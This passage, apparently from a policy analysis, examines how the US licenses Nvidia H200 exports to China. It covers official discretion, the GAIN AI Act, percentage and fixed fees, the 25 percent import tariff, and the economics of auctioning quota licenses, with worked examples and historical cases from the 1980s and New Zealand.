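
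Pressure from the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, may also have changed the standard. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. That week, when BIS defended its licensing after the House committee released license records, a spokesperson told CNBC that decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". This doesn't contradict the two sources, since officials can consult a department and then ignore its objections.

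The 1995 order lets the Operating Committee's chair overrule an objection, so doing so isn't improper in itself. Kessler's instructions would matter much more if they kept disputes from reaching the committee, where the other departments could have appealed. The timing is also unclear. If "recent months" means the summer and fall of 2026, the pressure came after the 879,868 approvals and may concern unpublished licenses.

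### Can officials reverse a decision?

BIS can reverse an approval until the chips ship. In May 2026 it could still have revoked every license in the published record with little harm to security. Once an H200 is in a Chinese data center, the US government can refuse repairs or future sales to its owner but can't get the chip back.

Officials who have the power to reverse a decision may also not use it. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite sources who say that Trump approved new curbs on Nvidia's China sales three times while Lutnick stalled them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting exports to the Singapore company Megaspeed. But the H20 ban in April 2025 shows that the government can stop sales quickly when senior officials agree. Discretion allows a fast response, but it also allows an official who favors the sales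 to do nothing.

### The GAIN AI Act: putting American buyers first

Congress has considered narrowing this discretion with a fixed test. The GAIN AI Act, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence, would make sellers show that American customers don't want the chips before any go to China or about two dozen other "countries of concern". The Senate version has these main requirements, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025):

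- The seller gives public notice of the planned sale, and American buyers get the right to purchase the chips first.
- The seller has no backlog of American orders for them.
- The seller cannot reasonably foresee that the sale will cause a backlog in the next 12 months.

An earlier text in the Congressional Record (2025) also covered backlogs for comparable chips and barred sellers from giving foreign buyers better prices or terms. Officials would have to deny any application that lacked the certification.

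Suppose Tencent orders 75,000 chips. After the public notice, American companies could take 20,000 of them, leaving 55,000. If Nvidia also had American orders that it couldn't fill within a normal time, it couldn't certify at all and Tencent would get nothing. On a literal reading, one American university waiting too long for 100 chips could block the whole sale. The bill works like a cap that falls to zero whenever American customers are short of chips. Officials could still refuse a sale that passed the test. The test also wouldn't help them decide which Chinese buyers are safe, since it would be the same for a military contractor and a hospital.

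Supporters of the bill point to the chip shortage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backs the bill, notes that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, were sold out about 12 months ahead. Microsoft, a major chip buyer, also supported the bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it.

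The chip industry's main complaint is that the requirements are impractical, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* (2025) calls them "impossible to comply with as a practical matter". Brookings argues that a Chinese buyer will offer less, or go elsewhere, if an American company can take its order at the last minute. The definition of "backlog" also depends on what counts as a normal delivery time, which regulators could dispute after the fact. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* adds that startups and universities mostly lack the money to buy advanced chips, so priority wouldn't help them much.

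Brookings also argues, quoting Amazon and Microsoft executives, that American AI companies are now short of electricity rather than chips. This partly weakens its own warning. If American companies have all the chips they can power, there is little backlog and the bill blocks few sales. If they are short of chips, the bill blocks many sales, but each exported chip is one that an American company wanted. The objections about vague wording and public notice are stronger because they apply whether or not there is a shortage.

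The White House also opposed the bill. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate included it in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. BIS adopted a milder form of the idea in its January 2026 rule. Sellers don't have to announce a sale or offer the chips to Americans first, and applications that fail the rule's test on American orders face a presumption of denial instead of automatic denial.

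The GAIN AI Act is not law. BillTrack50's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the House bill as in committee in April 2026, and the bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first. Congress has turned to other limits. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott agreed to add three export-control bills to this year's defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The most important, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Officials would have no discretion over those chips but would still review H200 applications case by case.

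## Charging a fixed fee or a share of sales

When too many firms want licenses, a charge leads firms that value a license at less than that amount to drop out. Officials then review the rest.

A processing fee covers only the cost of the review. Suppose ten officials spent six months on the 21 applications from Nvidia and AMD, at a cost of $1 million. That is about 30 cents for each of the 3.4 million chips requested, far too little to change anyone's order. As a flat fee it would be about $48,000 per application, which might put off a university that wants eight chips but not Tencent. (US law doesn't let BIS charge even this much.)

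A fixed fee per chip, such as $5,000, stays the same whatever the chip sells for, while a fee set as a percentage of sales rises and falls with the price. Both can reduce the number of chips sold, but by different amounts.

### Who bears a 25 percent charge

The effect of the charge depends on how much of it the seller can absorb, and Nvidia can absorb a lot. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 75 percent for the quarter that ended in July 2026. If that company-wide figure also holds for a $30,000 chip, the chip costs $7,500 to make.

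Suppose Nvidia is the only seller, its most profitable price is $30,000, and demand is a straight line. It would then sell 100,000 chips at $30,000 and none at $52,500. With straight-line demand, the most profitable price is halfway between the seller's cost and the price at which sales stop.

A 25 percent charge leaves Nvidia 75 cents of each dollar, but the chip still costs $7,500 to make. Nvidia therefore needs a price of $10,000 just to break even, and it sets its price as if its cost had risen to that level:

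- Best price without the charge: ($52,500 + $7,500) ÷ 2 = $30,000
- Best price with the charge: ($52,500 + $10,000) ÷ 2 = $31,250

The government collects $7,812 per chip. Buyers bear $1,250 of it and Nvidia bears the rest. A fixed sum of the same size has a larger effect on sales:

| Charge | Buyer pays | Nvidia keeps | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $30,000 | 100,000 |
| 25 percent of the price | $31,250 | $23,438 | 94,400 |
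| $7,812 per chip | $33,906 | $26,094 | 82,600 |

The percentage reduces sales less because it also takes a quarter of any price increase, so Nvidia gains less by raising its price.

This result depends on the shape of demand. If each 1 percent increase in price always reduced Nvidia's sales by the same percentage, its most profitable price would be a fixed multiple of its cost (four times, with these numbers). The price would rise to $40,000, buyers would bear the whole charge, and sales would fall by about a third. Outsiders don't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

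If a cap limits sales and Nvidia has already raised its price to what buyers will pay, a moderate charge reduces Nvidia's profit without changing the price or the quantity sold.

### A fixed fee with five buyers

In the example with five buyers, the government has 100,000 licenses and the companies want 160,000. Suppose the government charges a fixed fee per license. If the companies still want more licenses than are available at that fee, each gets the same fraction of what it asked for, which is called pro rata rationing.

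| Fee | Licenses wanted | Licenses sold | Government revenue | License value to the buyers, before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 140,000 | 100,000 | $300 million | $843 million |
| $6,900 | 110,000 | 100,000 | $690 million | $964 million |
| $8,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 | $560 million | $780 million |

At a fee of $3,000, only E drops out. The other four each get 71 percent of the licenses they want, so D, which values a license at $4,000, receives 21,400 while A gets fewer than it wants. At $8,000, C, D and E drop out, and 30,000 licenses go unused. The best possible allocation is worth $990 million, and an official can reach it only with a fee of about $7,000, the clearing price. An auction would set that price from the bids and raise about $700 million.

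The official has to guess the clearing price, and the companies that know the most about it have a reason to understate it. Rationing also gives them a reason to request more licenses than they want. If A asks for 80,000 licenses instead of 40,000 at the $3,000 fee, it gets everything it wants and the others get less. The official could raise the fee every few months until the requests fit the cap, or lower it if licenses go unsold. But buyers who expect a lower fee next quarter may wait for it.

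To set a percentage charge, the official would need to know how the seller will respond as well as what the buyers will pay. In this example, 25 percent of the $30,000 price is $7,500, just above what a license is worth to C. If the seller adds the charge to its price, only A and B buy, and 30,000 licenses go unused. If the seller absorbs the charge, the five companies still want a total of 160,000 chips, and officials have to ration them.

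### Could a fee equal the security harm?

The government could set a fee without guessing the clearing price by charging an amount equal to the harm each sale does to national security, an approach that goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Such a fee stops exactly the sales that are worth less than the harm they do, and the government doesn't need a cap.

The seller's market power complicates this less than one might expect. If P is the price, c the production cost, h the harm per chip and Q the quantity, the gain to the United States, counting Nvidia's profit and the fee revenue together, is:

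- US gain = (P − c − h) × Q

With a fee of t per chip, Nvidia's profit is (P − c − t) × Q. When t equals h, this is the same as the formula for the American gain, so the price that is best for Nvidia is also best for the United States. Counting the gains of Chinese buyers, which this leaves out, would call for a lower fee, because Nvidia's high price already keeps sales down. Competition from AMD would call for a slightly higher fee, because it lowers prices and so passes some of the American gain to Chinese buyers.

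The harder condition to meet is that officials must know h, and that h must be about the same for every buyer and every chip. But h differs between a shopping site and a military contractor.

A percentage of the price follows the harm even less closely. If Nvidia cuts its price to compete with Huawei, the charge falls while the chip can do as much damage as before. The two American charges show how far apart price and computing power can be. The H20, which paid 15 percent, is rated at about 2,400 TPP, and the H200, which pays 25 percent, at about 15,800. If they sell for $12,000 and $30,000, which are rough guesses, the H20 paid about $750 per 1,000 TPP and the H200 pays about $475. The weaker chip paid the higher charge for its computing power. (It has a lot of fast memory for its speed, which makes it better at running models than its TPP suggests.)

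One advantage of charging a share of sales is that if better AI pushes up both the price of chips and the harm they can do, the charge rises without anyone revising it.

### The 15 percent arrangement of August 2025

President Trump first asked for an H20 charge of 20 percent, then agreed to 15 with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on August 6, and the Commerce Department approved the licenses two days later, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. The administration never put the arrangement in a regulation, Geddry (2026) writes in *The Sticker Price of National Security*, and said only that it expected to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue.

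One Wall Street firm estimated that this would raise about $2 billion. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, which lists geopolitics and stronger competition in China as the causes. Fifteen percent of those sales is $7.5 million.

### The 25 percent charge on the H200

The second rate was also a compromise. Huang told House investigators in December 2026 that Trump opened at 50 percent, Huang proposed 15, and Trump settled on 25, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Nothing in this account suggests that either man tried to estimate the security harm.

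This time the government collects the money as an import tariff, which it can do only if the chips enter the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for Tencent would normally have no reason to cross the Pacific. It now goes through these steps:

1. Nvidia ships the chip from Taiwan to the United States.
2. Customs assesses a 25 percent duty on its value when it arrives.
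3. An independent laboratory tests a sample of the batch.
4. If Nvidia holds an export license for the buyer, it ships the chip on to China.

The tariff took effect on January 15, 2026, the same day as the BIS rule that requires the testing. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the proclamation that set the tariff, exempts chips for American data centers, startups, research, repairs, consumer products, civilian industry and the public sector. The commerce secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the US technology supply chain. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can usually claim when they re-export goods.

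These exemptions are so broad that the tariff may reach few chips besides those going to China or other foreign buyers. In *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the tariff would apply to any chips for domestic use. Some media reports say it is widely accepted that the chips are tested in the United States so that the government can collect the money. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees in Congress, call the arrangement an apparently unconstitutional export tax in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Huang says the arrangement is a regulation, not a deal.

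Nvidia owes the duty when the chip enters the United States, even if the chip never reaches its buyer, which could happen if Beijing turns the shipment away. If the fee were payable on delivery, the government would bear the risk of a failed delivery.

### How much money has come in

Customs data show $955 million in tariffs assessed on this class of chips through early November 2026, according to *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor, a critic of the president, attributes between $600 million and $820 million of that to Nvidia's China sales. The lower figure is a quarter of the $2.4 billion in licensed sales that Nvidia reported for its third quarter. The rest of the tariffs may come from AMD or from imports that didn't qualify for an exemption. Taylor found no official account of what the government collected, how it valued the chips or where the money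 went.

The value customs assigns to the chips could greatly affect the charge. At 25 percent, $955 million in duty implies about $3.8 billion worth of chips, or roughly 127,000 chips at $30,000 each. But around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. If importers had paid duty on all of them, the average declared value would have been at most about $6,400. Either the Hong Kong figure is too high, or importers never paid duty on many of those chips, or they declared them at far less than their sale price. The last is possible if customs used the price Nvidia pays its manufacturer rather than the price Tencent pays Nvidia. The real charge would then be much less than 25 percent of sales.

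### Promises of investment as payment in kind

Governments can also gain access to chips by investing in the United States instead of paying a fee. In May 2025, the White House said that the United Arab Emirates would fund data centers in the United States at least as large as the ones it builds at home. That November, the Commerce Department approved exports of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to each of two companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Both countries had also promised very large investments in the American economy.

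An investment promise costs the buyer much less than its headline amount, because the buyer owns what it pays for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer promises to invest $1 billion in the United States but would have invested $400 million there anyway, so only $600 million is new. If the new money earns 6 percent a year instead of the 8 percent it could earn elsewhere, the promise costs the buyer $12 million a year. A 25 percent charge on a $1 billion chip order would cost the buyer up to $250 million at once.

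The United States may still gain more than the investor gives up, for example through new power plants or tax revenue. But officials can compare two fees much more easily than they can compare one buyer's data center with another's factory. Timing is also a problem because chips can arrive within months, while data centers take years. Officials could approve the chips in batches and release each one only after checking that the buyer has made the previous round of investment. Even then, the size of an investment doesn't show how the buyer will use its chips.

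### Arguments for charging

The simplest argument for charging is revenue. If the government is going to allow the sales anyway, it may as well collect part of the quota rent instead of leaving it to Nvidia or the Chinese buyers. This seems right, but the sums are small. The Tax Policy Center estimates that the 2025 tax and spending law created a $4.1 trillion budget gap, and $955 million is about 0.02 percent of that.

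Nvidia's supporters also say that sales to China pay for American research. Huang puts the market Nvidia has left behind at about $100 billion a year. But Nvidia's net income was $54 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and its operating expenses, which include research, were $8.2 billion. It doesn't need a few billion dollars from China to pay its engineers. The argument is stronger for AMD, and for a much larger opening of the market, because firms invest more when they expect more customers. The argument also supports allowing sales rather than charging for them, since a charge takes away some of the money that would fund research.

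The third argument is that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on them. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In the same article, the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise gives the main reply, that Beijing would rather build up demand for its own chip industry. Chinese developers still seem to want Nvidia chips. The article reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. So Chinese developers do depend on American chips for now, but it's hard to attribute that to the licensed sales. A charge would weaken this dependence slightly if it raised the price of the chips.

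### Arguments against charging

Critics object that the government is putting a price on security. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said of the 15 percent arrangement, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips." A group of senators pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that Trump allowed H200 sales hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips to China.

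A defender of the charge can reply that the government accepts some risk with any approval, and accepts the same risk without being paid when the license is free. That is true of a sale the government would have approved anyway. But if the money leads it to approve a sale it would otherwise have refused, the charge has to be large enough to make up for the harm, and as Geddry argues, the price of a license doesn't measure the risk of granting it.

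The more serious worry is that officials will approve sales to raise revenue. At $7,500 per chip, the 879,868 chips that BIS approved by May would have brought in $6.6 billion if they had all shipped. Licensing officers don't keep any of this, and they approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, so revenue wasn't the only consideration. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers also shows that the administration will accept lost sales, since the investment bank Jefferies expects it to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year. But chips sold to data centers in Malaysia don't go through the United States and aren't subject to the 25 percent duty, so blocking those sales costs the Treasury much less than blocking sales to China would.

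The pressure is probably strongest on the president, who set the rate himself. Trump has also said he considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia, according to Cameron. A share of profits wouldn't change the price that maximizes Nvidia's profit, as a share of sales does, but it would give the government a financial interest in every chip the company sells, including chips that BIS is supposed to refuse to license.

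## Auctioning import and export quotas, and who gets the gain

Officials don't have to guess the clearing price in an auction, as they do when they set a fixed fee. Economists worked out much of the theory for trade in the 1980s, when the United States considered auctioning import quotas. The country was buying the restricted goods then, but it sells AI chips, so some of the conclusions reverse.

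### The US proposal of the 1980s

At the time, the United States limited imports of steel, clothing, machine tools, sugar and cheese. Many of the limits were "voluntary export restraints", under which another country's government agreed to limit its companies' shipments. The restraints raised the price of the goods in America by making them scarce. Because the exporting government chose who could ship, its companies collected the quota rent.

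Under the proposal, the Treasury would sell import licenses instead. An American importer who had to pay $2 for the right to bring in a shirt would offer the foreign maker $2 less for it. Shoppers would pay the same as before, and the Treasury would collect the $2. The economist Alan Blinder wrote in *Business Week* that such auctions "create winners, but no losers", at least among Americans.

Two groups estimated the revenue at billions of dollars a year. Parker (1987), in *Revenue Estimate for Auctioning Existing Import Quotas*, a memo for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), put it at $3.7 billion for 1987. Fred Bergsten and three colleagues at the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, arrived at $5.15 billion:

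| Industry | CBO ($ million) | Bergsten and colleagues ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Textiles and apparel | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Steel | 700 | 1,330 |
| Sugar | 300 | 300 |
| Dairy | 200 | 200 |
| Machine tools | 100 | 320 |
| Total | 3,700 | 5,150 |

The sugar quota let in about 2 billion pounds a year. Sugar cost 21 to 22 cents a pound in the United States and 7 to 8 cents abroad, so an importer would pay up to about 15 cents for the right to bring in a pound, or $300 million a year for the whole quota. Clothing has no single world price, so Parker estimated the value of clothing quotas from Hong Kong, where exporters bought and sold them for an average of about 20 percent of the goods' value.

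Both estimates assume perfect competition, meaning that no foreign company is large enough to set its own price and that bidders don't collude. Parker also assumed that foreign governments would keep restraining their exports after their companies lost the rent, though they would have had little reason to. He warned that revenue could be much lower if either assumption failed.

License values also change a lot over time. The Congressional Budget Office's *Economic Assessment of Auctioning Existing Import Quotas* (1989) estimated them at only $2.6 billion for 1990. Steel contributed nothing to that total, because a cheaper dollar had made American steel competitive and importers no longer wanted as much foreign steel as the limits allowed. The value of the cheese quota had fallen from $173 million to about $70 million as American and world prices moved closer together. The CBO staff also noted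 that one cooperative made nearly all the Swiss-type cheese that Finland sold under the quota, which is far from perfect competition.

Feenstra (1989), in *Auctioning U.S. Import Quotas, Foreign Response, and Alternative Policies*, took the two revenue totals as given and asked how much the auctions would cost foreign producers compared with free trade. He also assumed perfect competition, but treated the United States as a buyer so large that its quotas push down the prices foreign producers receive. South Korean steelmakers earned $41.9 million in rent from American and European quotas and were $32.4 million better off than under free trade. If an auction took the rent, they would be $9.5 million worse off than under free trade, a loss of about 20 cents for each dollar collected. For textiles and apparel the loss was $1.80 for each dollar, because those quotas were much tighter.

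Across all the industries, foreign producers would lose $4.8 billion to $6.1 billion a year, more than the auctions would raise. Feenstra thought this could provoke retaliation, so he proposed a compromise. Foreign companies would ship part of their quota tariff-free and keep the rent on it, and the United States would collect a tariff on the rest. If officials set the split so that foreign producers did as well as under free trade, this would raise $0.67 billion to $1.55 billion, none of it from textiles. That figure is lower than the other two because the policy is gentler on foreign producers, not because Feenstra disputed the value of the quotas.

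### How a dominant seller can make licenses worthless

The estimates assume the market sets the foreign seller's price. Krishna (1989), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, instead models a good made by one company that can change its price in response to the cap. The government announces the cap, the company sets its price, and then the licenses are sold.

In the example with five Chinese buyers, the cap is 100,000 chips, each chip sells for $30,000, and buyer C sets the clearing price by valuing a license at $7,000. The auction would raise $700 million. But the seller can work out that the 100,000th chip is worth $37,000 to its buyer. If it charges $37,000, it still sells 100,000 chips, and C has nothing left to bid for the license. The license price falls to zero and the $700 million goes to the seller. A lower chip price would leave some of that money to the Treasury, and a higher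 one would reduce sales below the cap.

The result holds for any cap that keeps sales below demand, as long as the seller can charge a separate price in the capped market. Raising the price normally reduces sales. Under such a cap, however, buyers want more chips than the cap allows, so the seller can raise the price until demand falls to the cap without losing any sales.

For the importing country in Krishna's model, this is worse than having no quota. Its consumers pay more and its treasury gets nothing.

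### When the seller has to charge one world price

If customers can buy the good wherever it is cheapest, the seller has to charge everyone the same price, and raising it drives away customers in countries without a cap. Krishna worked out how tight the cap must be in this case before a license is worth anything.

Suppose that a 1 percent price increase always reduces sales by about e percent, in every country. At a price P, the capped country would buy N × P^(−e) chips if it could, and the rest of the world buys n × P^(−e). Each chip costs c to make. Without a cap, the most profitable price is:

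- P = c × e ÷ (e − 1)

Now the government caps imports at V. While a license is worth something, the capped country buys V chips whatever the seller charges, so the seller's profit is:

- Profit = (P − c) × (V + n × P^(−e))

A $1 increase in price brings in $1 more on every chip sold, and it costs the seller its margin on the chips that the rest of the world stops buying. These balance when:

- V + n × P^(−e) = (P − c) × e × n × P^(−e−1)

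The license price reaches zero when the capped country wants exactly V chips, so that V = N × P^(−e). Substituting this and dividing by n × P^(−e) gives:

- P = c × e ÷ (e − 1 − N/n)

This price is higher than the uncapped one, so the capped country would want fewer chips at it. The ratio of the two prices, raised to the power e, shows how many fewer. A license has a positive price only if:

- Cap < unrestricted sales × ((e − 1 − N/n) ÷ (e − 1))^e

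N/n is the size of the capped market relative to the rest of the world. With e = 3 and two markets of equal size, the bracket is 1/2, and its cube gives a threshold of 12.5 percent, so the government could cut imports by 80 percent and its licenses would still sell for nothing. If the capped market is only 15 percent as large as the rest of the world, the bracket is 0.925 and the threshold is about 79 percent, because the seller won't risk most of its business to get more out of a small market.

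| e | N/n | Licenses have a price if the cap is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.5% of unrestricted sales |
| 3 | 0.15 | 79% |
| 4/3 | 0.15 | 45% |
| 4/3 | 1/3 or more | Never |

The lower two rows set e so that a 75 percent gross margin, like Nvidia's, would be the seller's best choice. Companies with high margins usually have customers who don't leave easily, and such companies are best able to drive the license price to zero.

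In this model, when demand responds to price equally at home and abroad, an auctioned quota always leaves the importing country worse off than free trade. The country can gain only if its own buyers are less sensitive to price than buyers elsewhere.

### Exceptions to the zero price

Krishna didn't claim that real license auctions raise nothing. Licenses can have value when demand is uncertain. Suppose a seller must fix its price for the year, each chip costs $7,500 to make, and the highest price at which buyers will take the whole cap of 100,000 chips is equally likely to be $32,000 or $42,000. If the seller charges $32,000, it sells out either way and earns $2.45 billion. If it charges $42,000, it earns $1.73 billion on average, assuming weak demand means no sales at all. So it charges $32,000. A license is then equally likely to be worth $10,000 or nothing, and a bidder might pay up to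 $5,000 for it. Nvidia can change its price between orders, so this effect probably matters less for chips than for goods with yearly price lists.

A license also has a price when the dominant company is a domestic competitor of the imports. With imports limited by the quota, that company raises its own price, some customers turn to the imported product, and the right to import becomes valuable. (If customers use the two products together, so that a higher price for one reduces demand for the other, the license is worth nothing.) The country still loses overall, because its consumers buy less of a product that was already overpriced. This case doesn't describe Nvidia, which makes the product that the cap restricts.

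Selling the licenses before the seller sets its chip price doesn't reliably help. Krishna tried that order in the model with one world price and found that when buyers understood that licenses were limited, many license prices were possible, including zero unless the cap was quite tight. If the seller sets a separate price for China, it can still charge $37,000 for the chip after a buyer has paid for a license, and a buyer who expects that won't bid. The government could make the seller commit to a chip price before the auction, but a seller that also supplies networking equipment and support could raise the prices of those instead.

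Competition between sellers helps more. Krishna (1988), in a companion paper with the same main title, studied several identical sellers under one shared cap. If one of them raises its price, some of its customers use their licenses to buy from the others. Let s be the number of sellers and σ the percentage by which one seller's sales fall, relative to a rival's, when its relative price rises by 1 percent. To shorten the formula, let k = σ × (s − 1). Licenses have a price only if:

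- Cap < unrestricted sales × [(k − s)(k + e) ÷ (k(k + e − s))]^e

| Sellers (s) | Ease of switching (σ) | Licenses have a price if the cap is below (e = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or less | Never |
| 2 | 4 | 70% of unrestricted sales |
| 3 | 4 | 87% |
| 2 | 10 | 95% |

With many sellers, or products that are nearly the same, the threshold approaches 100 percent and the estimates of the 1980s become reasonable.

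Tan (2000) found that a country importing from two foreign companies could gain by setting the quota at the free-trade quantity, giving the two companies some of the licenses and auctioning the rest. A seller that owns licenses loses less when their price rises, so it has less reason to push that price down. The result concerns the welfare of the importing country, which for AI chips is China.

### Chinese companies as bidders

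Chip sales to China fit the version of the argument with separate markets. A Chinese company can't legally buy an H200 in Texas and ship it home, and an American company can't buy up cheap chips in Shenzhen, so Nvidia can set a separate price for China. It can even set one for each customer, because a US license names the buyer and the buyer can't resell it.

In the five-buyer example, the cap of 100,000 chips creates $990 million of license value, measured from a chip price of $30,000. The seller's pricing determines how the parties divide it:

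| Arrangement | Treasury | Seller's extra profit | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price stays at $30,000, buyers bid | $700 million | 0 | $290 million |
| Seller raises the price to $37,000, buyers bid | 0 | $700 million | $290 million |
| Seller charges each buyer the most it will pay | 0 | $990 million | 0 |
| Seller adjusts its price, reserve price of $5,000 | $500 million | $200 million | $290 million |

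In the last row, nobody can get a license for less than $5,000. C will pay $37,000 in all, so the seller has to lower the chip price to $32,000 to sell the 100,000th chip. A reserve price works like a fixed fee combined with a cap, and if Chinese companies do the bidding, it would probably bring in nearly all the revenue.

If the reserve price is too high, the seller will prefer to sell fewer chips, and the limit depends on what the chips cost it. At $7,500 a chip, the limit in this example is $22,500. But if supplying China means giving up sales elsewhere worth $25,000 a chip, the limit is only $5,000. Even with an auction, officials would have to estimate this limit.

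A rival's chips hold down a seller's price only if both companies' chips fall under the same cap. If Nvidia and AMD compete for buyers whose licenses are good for either company's chips, each has a reason to keep its price down, and some of the rent may go to the Treasury. The January 2026 rule limits each maker separately, so each company would be the only seller to the holders of its own licenses and could raise its price enough to take the licenses' value for itself. Even a shared cap might not help much, since many Chinese developers have written their software for Nvidia's chips and can't switch easily.

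Huawei's chips, which are outside the cap, limit how much Chinese companies will pay for an H200 and so reduce the quota rent. Smuggled and rented chips have the same effect. Nvidia can still raise its price to that lower maximum, which would make a license worth nothing.

### Nvidia and AMD as bidders

If the chipmakers bid instead, they can't make a license worthless by raising the price of a chip, because a higher price makes the license more valuable to them. A license is worth a seller's whole profit on the chip. At a price of $37,000 and a cost of $7,500, that profit is $29,500, compared with the $7,000 that C would bid. An auction among sellers could in principle capture the ordinary monopoly profit as well as the quota rent.

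The difficulty is that there are only two important sellers. Suppose AMD wants 30,000 of the 100,000 licenses and would earn $10,000 on each, and that all winners pay the same price. To win every license, Nvidia has to pay at least $10,000 for each one:

- Nvidia takes all: 100,000 × ($29,500 − $10,000) = $1.95 billion
- Nvidia leaves 30,000 for AMD and pays nothing: 70,000 × $29,500 = $2.07 billion

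Nvidia does better by bidding for only 70,000, assuming its chip price stays the same. The two companies' requests then total exactly 100,000, and the license price falls to zero or to the reserve price. They can reach this result without speaking to each other. If AMD wanted only 20,000 licenses, Nvidia would have even less to gain from competing for them.

Other American companies, such as firms that build Nvidia's chips into servers, could also bid. They wouldn't add much competition, because they have to buy the chips from Nvidia, which can raise its price to them just as it can to a Chinese buyer. They would bid seriously only if they already had chips or a fixed-price contract.

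### Does it matter if Nvidia gets the money?

For the Americans who wanted to auction import quotas, zero revenue meant failure, because the rent stayed in Japan, South Korea or Hong Kong. With a cap on chip exports, an American company may already be collecting it. If Nvidia charges Chinese buyers all they will pay, an auction moves money from Nvidia's shareholders to the Treasury, which already gets a share of Nvidia's profit through the corporate income tax. The gain to the country as a whole would be small, although there may be good reasons to prefer that taxpayers get the money. (Some of the shareholders are foreign.)

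If Nvidia had been selling below the scarcity price, perhaps to keep large customers loyal or to keep developers away from Huawei, Chinese buyers would have been collecting the rent. An auction would take that rent from them and bring new money into the exporting country, but it might also weaken the loyalty that the low price was meant to secure.

Beijing could also collect the rent by auctioning the import licenses it already issues for the H200, as the United States considered doing with steel. Nvidia could respond to that auction, too, by raising its price. The Chinese limit is now much tighter than the American one, so American licenses resemble the steel quotas of 1990. An auction of 879,000 US licenses would raise almost nothing beyond the reserve price if Chinese companies expected to use only a fraction of them.

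### Import license auctions in New Zealand and Australia

Auctions of import licenses have usually produced positive prices, mostly for goods with many competing foreign suppliers. New Zealand ran the largest such program on record, auctioning licenses from 1981 to 1991 in over 400 product categories, including underwater spear guns and meat offal. Before the auctions, clothing manufacturers held some of the import licenses and left some of them unused, according to The Press' *Sharing the clothing market* (1981). This presumably suited them, since the imports would have competed with their own products.

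Any resident could submit sealed bids in New Zealand's import license auctions, and one man won under his dog's name. A license usually gave the right to import NZ$2,000 worth of a product, and winners paid what they had bid. McAfee, Takacs and Vincent (1999) calculate in *Tariffying auctions* that winning bids averaged 17.5 percent of the value of the imports in the late 1980s. The lowest winning bid ranged from close to zero in some categories to 76 percent of the import value in another. Auctions with resale records averaged 110 bidders in 1987 and 44 in 1990, so an auction with only two strong bidders would have been unusual.

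Some of the bidders were the sellers of the imported goods. In a 1991 footwear round in the New Zealand Gazette, Reebok's local arm won 250 licenses at NZ$200 each, about a tenth of the import value if a license covered the usual NZ$2,000. Only Reebok sells Reebok shoes, but it still had to pay because Bata and others were bidding for the same licenses. In a car round that closed in October 1987, a bidder in Christchurch paid NZ$1,010 each for seven licenses, or half the value of the imports, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Import Licence Tender Results*.

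The government didn't get the full value of the licenses. McAfee and colleagues compared the auction prices with 1,447 resales handled by one Auckland broker, mostly of clothing licenses. Bids had averaged 26 percent of the import value, and the same kinds of licenses later resold for 33 percent, after an adjustment for interest. It isn't clear why importers didn't bid more at the auctions, which were open to nearly everyone. McAfee and colleagues tentatively blame brokers, who bought licenses on speculation and then charged high prices to importers who ran short. If that's right, the resale prices overstate what the licenses were generally worth, and the government missed out on less than the price gap suggests.

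Defaults were a more basic problem. In the early years, a bidder could offer several prices for the same product, see the results, then default on the higher winning bids and keep the licenses it had won at lower prices. In 1986 the government began requiring large deposits before each auction, and the defaults stopped.

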